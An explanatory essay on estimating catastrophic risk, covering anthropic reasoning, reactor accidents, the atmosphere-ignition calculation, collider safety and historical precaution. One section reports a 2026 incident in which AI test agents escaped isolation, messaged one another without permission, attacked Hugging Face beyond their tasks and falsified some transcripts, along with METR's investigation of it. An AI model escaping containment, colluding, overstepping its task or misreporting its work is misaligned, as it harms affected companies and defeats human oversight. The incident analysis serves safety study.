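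Some people doubt that we can count our own survival as evidence, since we could not have observed anything else. In reply, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's geology and whose existence never depended on Earth's eruptions. The Martian can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence. An Earthling with the same facts knows only one thing more, "I am the Earthling", which reveals nothing about volcanoes. Thomas also compares two studies of diet, and the dispute is about which one human history resembles. In the first, a researcher seeks out centenarians and learns nothing from the fact that they all lived to 100. In the second, a researcher picks people at random in their youth and learns a great deal from finding that they all lived that long.

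*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, an online essay, applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. It compares a world where the Cold War had a 99% chance of ending in extinction with one where the chance was 10%. Survival was 90 times as likely in the second world, so someone who initially thought the two worlds equally likely should now give the first about a 1% chance. The calculation treats each person as a random draw from all the observers in their world. Theorists dispute rules of this kind. Thomas also acknowledges that his own conclusion depends on a contested view of when people should match their confidence to a known chance.

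If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk of extinction from natural causes is low. He discusses a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who took the age of *Homo sapiens* as 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times as likely if the natural extinction rate is 1 in 100 million a year as it is if the rate is 1 in 14,000. But people have had nuclear weapons for only 81 of those years, and the earlier years provide no evidence about the risk from these weapons.

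### Reactors: a forecast that met its data

Experts estimated the risk of a serious nuclear reactor accident before decades of operation provided a check. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. No large American power reactor had melted down, so the team could not estimate the risk by counting accidents. Instead, they listed faults that might start an accident, such as a broken pipe, followed each through the safety systems that would have to fail, and multiplied the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

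In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the study's general method but found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not determine whether the estimate was too high or too low. The commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

When a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979, American power reactors had run for about 450 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, which made the chance of a meltdown in that time just over 2%. The accident therefore suggested that the estimate was too low, but a single event is consistent with a wide range of rates, here from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 18,000 per reactor-year at 95% confidence. The study was more accurate about causes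 than about frequency. It had identified small leaks and human error as greater dangers than the sudden break of a large pipe, and at Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening.

By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) counted one failed reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, or one for every 3,600 reactor-years. But the three Fukushima reactors failed because of the same tsunami, so they are closer to one accident than three. If they are counted as one, and Three Mile Island is included even though it released far less radiation, there were three accidents, or one for every 4,800 reactor-years or so. At the 1975 rate, the expected number of meltdowns over the same period was 0.7, and the chance of three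 or more was only about 4%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rasmussen's team. They had analysed two American plants, while the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design with known weaknesses. Operators also changed equipment and training after each accident, so the accident rate was probably not constant. Even so, thousands of reactor-years and a few real accidents narrowed the plausible rates to within a factor of a few. Researchers cannot collect a similar record for catastrophes that would each kill most of humanity.

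### Near misses

Smaller failures are more common than catastrophes, and people can learn from them if they interpret them correctly. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The same kind of valve stuck open eighteen months later at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and at both plants the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. But the Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes someone worked out what was wrong and closed off the leak. Engineers at the manufacturer urged the company to send clearer instructions to its customers, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

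Davis-Besse avoided a worse accident through both its safeguards, which included an alert operator, and luck, because the plant was running at low power. What the event implies for other plants depends partly on how much weight each deserves.

A near miss is evidence about both how often dangerous faults begin and how reliably safeguards stop them. Suppose one person thinks faults begin in 1% of years and safeguards stop 99% of them, while a more worried person thinks faults begin in 10% of years and safeguards stop half. The probability of a near miss in a given year is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1%, on the first view and 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, on the second, so a near miss favours the more worried person's view by about five to one. But if both had already agreed that faults begin in 10% of years, the probabilities would be 9.9% and 5%, and it would favour the view of the person with more confidence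 in the safeguards by about two to one.

People tend to take too much comfort from a good outcome. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped checks that might have revealed a design flaw. In one version the mission succeeded, in another the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be in a favourable position, and in a third the mission failed. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

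In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on when a dust storm was likely. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, even though everyone had the same figure for the chance of damage. The risk felt smaller to them, although they had not recalculated it. Surviving a few storms is some evidence that storms are survivable, but it should have little effect on someone who already has a reliable figure.

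Since 1979, on the Lewis group's recommendation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated how likely serious incidents were to damage the reactor core, given the safeguards that were still working. This lets it count a near miss as a fraction of an accident. An incident with a 1-in-10 chance of core damage counts for much more than one with a 1-in-10,000 chance, even if both ended safely. The estimates come from models like those in the 1975 study and share some of its weaknesses, but they keep analysts from mistaking a lucky outcome for proof of safety.

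### The AI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards and acknowledged that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

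Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate without permission and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scoring worked rather than to steal answers. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents.

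The harm was limited. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, and found no sign of changes to its public models. The company was still checking whether customers' data were affected.

METR's investigation was independent but narrow. It mostly covered a single week and excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's planned remedies. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and said these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR said the report disclosed any other removals that were important to its conclusions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR did not intend its review to find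 the root cause.

Commentators drew very different conclusions. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in late July that the company had been careless with unpredictable software and that nothing fundamentally surprising had happened. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer quoted in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, blamed neglect of basic engineering. She argued that talk of machine autonomy lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected similarly to descriptions of the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy.

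Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was much more alarmed. Her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists what she had got wrong before the investigation, including the number of agents, their aims, and their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help others. To her, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating by single agents that researchers knew about six months earlier. She also feared that later agents might hide their actions better, leaving no warning as clear as this one. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that the harm could have been far greater if the agents had chosen a weaker and more critical target, such as a hospital.

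Some early judgements relied on reported facts that were later revised. Newport, like most commentators in July, thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR found that they already had a way to produce them. He later added a correction to *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (2026), which had given the impression that OpenAI launched only a small number of independent processes. METR's findings also weaken the claim of cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward, who told Scientific American that the AI had "not gone rogue" because it did what it was asked. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that the behaviour was rogue in the sense that nobody had intended it, which doesn't require malicious goals.

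Correcting the facts did not end the disagreement, because the two sides differ on how likely further escapes are. If careless containment was the cause, such incidents should become rare once companies isolate their tests properly, but if more capable agents will keep finding ways around controls, better isolation will only delay the next one. Both explanations made an escape from a poorly isolated test fairly likely, so the escape is weak evidence for one over the other. It is stronger evidence against a view that both sides reject, that agents would stay within their tasks without effective barriers.

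The limited damage is ambiguous in the same way as the good outcome at Davis-Besse. The barriers around the test failed. One safeguard worked when Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but nobody had designed the agents' narrow focus on their scores as a safeguard. A confident reader may expect future agents to be equally narrow, since companies train them to complete tasks, but a worried reader will reply that a different task could have made a more damaging target useful. The incident is also harder to interpret because the agents ran with reduced safeguards, unlike products on sale.

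The incident doesn't appear to settle the best question from the 2023 forecasting exercise, whether an AI could sustain itself and avoid shutdown. Cotra expected that within about six months agents would become capable of maintaining a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, which suggests she did not think they had already shown this ability.

The large number of agents may also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. The 700 agents influenced one another through shared messages, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700 separate ones, and researchers cannot estimate a rate from it as they can from reactor-years. To estimate a rate, they would have to run the same models many times in separate, secure copies of the test and vary the conditions, for example by giving some agents only tasks they can complete. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent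 root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to have the access this requires, including the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

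## Can a calculation stand in for evidence?

Engineers could eventually check their estimate of reactor accidents against decades of operation. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb couldn't rely on experience to learn whether it might ignite the atmosphere, because one bad result would have killed everyone. They relied on a calculation, and physicists later did the same for particle colliders.

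### Would the bomb ignite the air?

In July 1942, a small group of theorists met in Berkeley, California. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among them. They discussed a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei fuse and release energy. Teller asked whether the same heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion set off more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

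Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Philip Ball's article in Nautilus dates their meeting to July 1943, but Bethe remembered it as 1942, which fits the date of the Berkeley discussions. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had worked on the problem straight away and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". He said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed, but that Compton never saw the calculations and kept worrying.

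The physicists compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that the hot air would lose. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), mostly as fast-moving fragments. The fragments collide with other nuclei and heat them, which could cause more fusion. But some of the energy passes to electrons, and hot electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor:

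$$S = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy gain}}$$

If *S* is above 1, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a worst case in which nuclei fuse whenever they touch and every fusion releases the full 17.7 MeV. If the reaction died out even under these assumptions, it would also die out under more realistic ones.

*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of Los Alamos, describes such a calculation from early in the project. At 3 MeV, or about 35 billion degrees, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That was about 100 times the temperature needed to ignite a hydrogen bomb's fuel, and even further above what a fission bomb was expected to reach.

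Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the best-known account of the calculation, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in August 1946, 13 months after the first bomb test. Popular accounts sometimes misdate it. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) places it about six months before the test. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written an earlier report in 1943, which is still unpublished. The physicists therefore had an answer before the test, but nobody can be sure they reached it by exactly the same reasoning as in 1946.

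The 1946 report concluded that energy losses would exceed gains at every temperature, though the safety factor shrank as the temperature rose. A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air. Bringing a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV would take about 1.5 million kilograms of fissile material, even if all its energy went into the air. In a larger fireball, electrons would lose more energy by colliding with light. The three physicists nevertheless mentioned a "distant probability" that a more complicated kind of burning could keep going. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

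That work followed in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often such nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The experimenters, whose superiors did not directly tell them what the data were for, found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller said that these measurements and later calculations had changed the physicists' assurance from a chance of "one in a million" to "none at all".

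### Where "three in a million" came from

Many retellings give the chance of ignition as three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who described a conversation with Compton. In a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. An addendum to Horgan's interview changes this to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

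No known calculation produced either number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. A safety factor of 60 means that losses would be 60 times gains if the physicists' assumptions were correct, not that the chance of disaster was one in 60.

When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe answered that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had probably made the number up. Kent thinks Compton did give Buck the figure, because Compton apparently never corrected him, even though Buck's article made Compton look willing to gamble with everyone's lives.

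Bethe was right that the physicists had not calculated a probability. But their calculation ruled out ignition only if their theory and assumptions were sound, and one can still ask how likely that was. Teller thought there had been some room for doubt. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the first test, in July, had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because it had required extrapolating further from known facts. He may have exaggerated the earlier doubt to make the hydrogen bomb sound safer.

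### A reaction left out

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the physics but had left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model. Those reactions supplied most of the explosion's energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew.

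Expert physicists can therefore miss a decisive reaction even when they know that lives depend on the answer. But the ignition calculation was less exposed to this mistake. The Bravo team were predicting the actual yield, so any missing source of energy made them wrong. The ignition team were setting a limit and had exaggerated the danger on purpose, so an error as large as Bravo's, a factor of two to four, would have used up only a small part of their margin of 60. A missing reaction would have been dangerous only if it were far more powerful than the ones they had considered, which included reactions with hydrogen in steam from the oceans.

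### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some feared this would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that turns ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Others feared that a collision could tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Critics of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, worried mainly about black holes.

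Physicists replied that similar collisions had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, particles from space that often carry more energy than any collider can supply, have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, in discussing the decay of empty space.

The cosmic-ray argument needs some care with strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving at high speed and may pass through without reacting. A collider collides two beams head-on, so its products can be almost at rest and may have more time to react. Dar and colleagues at CERN therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from these collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside new stars and blow them apart. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this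 to happen often.

Dar's group and the Brookhaven reviewers (Busza and colleagues) used these observations to calculate upper limits on the risk over the collider's ten-year life. Kent multiplied those limits by a world population of 6 billion.

| Limit | Chance of catastrophe at most | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
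| Dar and colleagues, main limit | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are limits of the same kind as the 3.7% for nuclear war, so the true risk could be zero. Kent objected that the physicists had presented them as reassuring in themselves. He doubted that anyone would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Dar's group had also written that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years. At their limit of 2 in a billion per year, one catastrophe would be expected over that time. Busza and colleagues first gave limits ten times higher than those in the table, and said that even 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew comments like this and said they relied on theoretical arguments that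 dangerous strangelets do not exist.

Kent then asked what limit would be low enough. British policy on nuclear waste allowed a risk of at most one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the whole population gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, and Kent argued for a much lower figure if future generations count. The leader of the CERN group, Alvaro de Rujula, called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. A better objection is that Kent's standard leaves out the benefits of research. Kent partly accepts this, but replies that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible.

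The cosmic-ray argument also has gaps. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes one that Kent noticed. If strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, those made in a collider could destroy the Earth, while most of those made in space would decay before reaching a star. The article stresses that such faults in the safety analyses do not mean the risk was high.

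### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues put Kent's kind of doubt into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. The risk in a safety report is P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument has no serious flaw. The probability that matters to everyone else is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not-}A)\,P(\text{not-}A)$$

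In their example, a report gives a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a lower reported risk would hardly reduce it. The next table keeps the reader's two estimates and changes only the reported risk.

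| Risk in the report | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

The last row is a real example. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of black holes at the LHC, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference.

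An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, because its model leaves something out, as with Castle Bravo, or because someone makes an arithmetic mistake. Longer arguments have more chances for each kind of error. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the strangelet analysis by Dar's group. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

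They also point to an actual flaw in reasoning from the Earth's survival. The Brookhaven collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted that this survival could mislead, since nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake had not hidden a larger risk. If Thomas is right that survival counts as ordinary evidence, the mistake may have been minor.

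### Are the extra numbers invented?

The formula follows from the rules of probability, but the two numbers that most affect the answer are guesses. Ord and colleagues support the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw with a study of biomedical papers. It estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

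The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. A flawed proof of safety does not make something dangerous. For example, an error in a proof that dropping a pencil cannot end the world would not make pencils dangerous. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the Earth, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. Physicists had at least proposed ways a collider could do so, but how plausible those were before anyone checked them depends on one's priors. A reader who puts the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument at one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000 gets a total almost identical to the reported risk.

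Anyone who refuses to guess and uses the reported figure as it stands has in effect set the extra term to zero. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an essay mainly about AI, argues that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever they cannot avoid a choice. That is a good reason to guess, but it does not make the guess accurate. The result is best used to test what a decision depends on, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought supporters should give a reason for believing it was that low.

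A stronger reply is that independent arguments lower the risk. Steven Giddings and Mangano gave three in their study of black holes. First, several physical theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago. Third, if they also lost their charge, they would either need longer than the Earth's remaining lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

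If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three would fail would be one in a billion. If the chance of disaster after they failed were still 1 in 1,000, the extra risk would drop from one in a million to one in a trillion. But arguments often share assumptions. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that defeats all three would raise the extra risk to about one in 10 million. Kent makes this point about strangelets, where the astronomical limits depend partly on the same theory as the arguments that strangelets are impossible.

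People can also look for shared errors directly. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent recommended that someone act as devil's advocate and search for ways things could go wrong. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate it. An argument that has survived such an attack is less likely to be flawed, though nobody knows how much less likely.

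### Why physicists could mostly agree

Decades of safe operation did little to settle these disputes, because a clean record at the LHC is almost equally likely whether the yearly risk is one in a million or one in a billion. The physicists reached broad agreement because they shared a theory from which they could work out what to compare. Someone who feared ignition had to explain how fusion could release energy faster than the air lost it. The physicists could also use the theory to work out which values of each uncertain quantity would make the danger greater, and then assume the most dangerous one. Finally, they could use it to identify a quantity that Oak Ridge could measure without an explosion.

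The other part of the evidence came from natural cosmic-ray collisions. Both sides could accept that the Moon would be gone if collisions at these energies easily destroyed planets, so its survival was strong evidence that they don't. Critics had to find specific differences between cosmic-ray and collider collisions, such as the speed of the products, and physicists could then look for a natural collision without that difference. LeCun and Yampolskiy have no agreed equation for the point at which an AI system escapes control, and no natural record like the Moon's to show what happens when such a system is built.

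## How have decisions taken before the evidence turned out?

The physicists who feared igniting the atmosphere had a theory that let them rule it out before the first nuclear test. People deciding about other dangerous technologies have usually had only a partial theory and a few early results, which their colleagues interpreted differently. In seven such disputes between 1939 and 2026, scientists and governments sometimes held back and sometimes went ahead, and later evidence has settled only some of their arguments.

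### Secrecy about fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, as Bernstein (1987) recounts in *Leo Szilard*. If a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a bomb could be thousands of times as powerful as any that existed, and Szilard feared that Germany would build it first. By early 1939 physicists knew that uranium nuclei split, but nobody had published a good measurement of how many neutrons each split released. Szilard asked his colleagues to keep such measurements secret.

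Enrico Fermi thought this was excessive. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, put it at 10%. Rabi didn't dispute the estimate but disagreed about what it justified, answering that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

Szilard persuaded several physicists to withhold their results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris declined, and in April 1939 his group published its measurement of the neutrons. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concluded that Joliot-Curie's paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. MIRI, which summarised her study in *New report*, notes that nobody had separately vetted this or her other conclusions.

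Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish their finding that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. German physicists measured less pure graphite, got a discouraging result, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

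Szilard was also trying to get a bomb built. He persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939, and Physics World credits that letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. Grace found that the letter prompted a government committee on uranium, but that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Szilard was right about the physics years before most of his colleagues. His fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, but Germany never came close to building one.

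### The hydrogen bomb

Fermi and Rabi faced another such decision ten years later. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission considered whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The commissioners wrote in a memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that the weapon would obliterate 100 square miles or more.

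Their scientific advisers on the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October that a concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. They had little evidence for this. Theory could not show whether a design would work, and no experiment short of building and testing a bomb would add much confidence. Six of the eight members present thought humanity would be better off if nobody demonstrated that the bomb was possible.

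No member supported an all-out effort. The majority of six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, while Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. Fermi and Rabi thought that outsiders could very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge. Both groups objected morally and wrote of genocide, but the majority also relied on forecasts. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade, doubted that American work would deter it from trying, and argued that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

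Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, including Edward Teller and Atomic Energy Commissioner Lewis Strauss, expected the Soviet Union to build one whatever America did. President Truman agreed that the work should continue and announced this in January 1950.

The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, well within the committee's five-year forecast. The design that the advisers had discussed did not work, and the successful one used an idea that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had in 1951. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a full two-stage one in November 1955, about six years after the majority had said it was uncertain whether the Soviets would succeed within ten years.

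The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of America's two weapons laboratories, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. But the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both may be right. Sakharov's account suggests that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet project, while York argued that the United States could have waited safely because it had so many atomic bombs. Nobody can check what either country would have done if Truman had refused.

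### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying tumour virus genes could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer, or that experiments could spread antibiotic resistance. They had almost no evidence either way. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to postpone the experiments that worried them most.

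The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), the participants agreed that research should continue under strict guidelines, and their conclusions influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now opposed restrictions. A few biologists thought the proposed rules were too weak.

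The NIH's 1976 rules on recombinant DNA required stronger containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Some had to use bacteria that researchers had weakened so that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Meanwhile, to test one of the fears, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH loosened its rules from 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval. Biologists have since done a great many recombinant DNA experiments, and none is known to have caused an epidemic.

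The original fear therefore seems to have been greatly exaggerated, at least for ordinary experiments. That doesn't mean the pause was a mistake, since it delayed most work by less than a year and in 1974 nobody had tested whether a bacterium could spread a tumour virus. The biologists could test part of the danger on mice in a sealed room, whereas Oppenheimer's committee could learn nothing decisive without a full explosion.

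### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland forecast that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

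$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The evidence that CFCs would deplete ozone consisted of laboratory chemistry and measurements showing that CFCs were building up in the air. Nobody had observed any loss of ozone, and manufacturers, led by the chemical company DuPont, argued that governments should not regulate based on an unproven theory. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, but most did not. The use of CFCs in refrigeration and other applications continued to grow.

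Scientific forecasts then became more reassuring. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone. By 1984, after new measurements of reaction rates, its estimate had fallen to 2% to 4%.

In 1985, British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted this because, as with the Castle Bravo test, experts had left out some reactions, in this case ones that take place on particles in very cold clouds. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Research aircraft were flying into the ozone hole at the time, and shortly after the agreement scientists announced that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide was highest. Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine reacts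 with ozone.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies, dates the first credible warning about CFCs to 1974, 13 years before a strong international response. Slides by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without controls, which lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause of the damage, but not about where it would first appear. The American ban of 1978 now looks wise, although several later forecasts made it look too cautious.

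### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Government scientists forecast that it might cause an epidemic the next winter. As Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the outbreak fitted three popular theories. New strains tended to appear at the end of one flu season and spread in the next, major epidemics seemed to come every 11 years, and dangerous strains seemed to return after 60 or 70 years.

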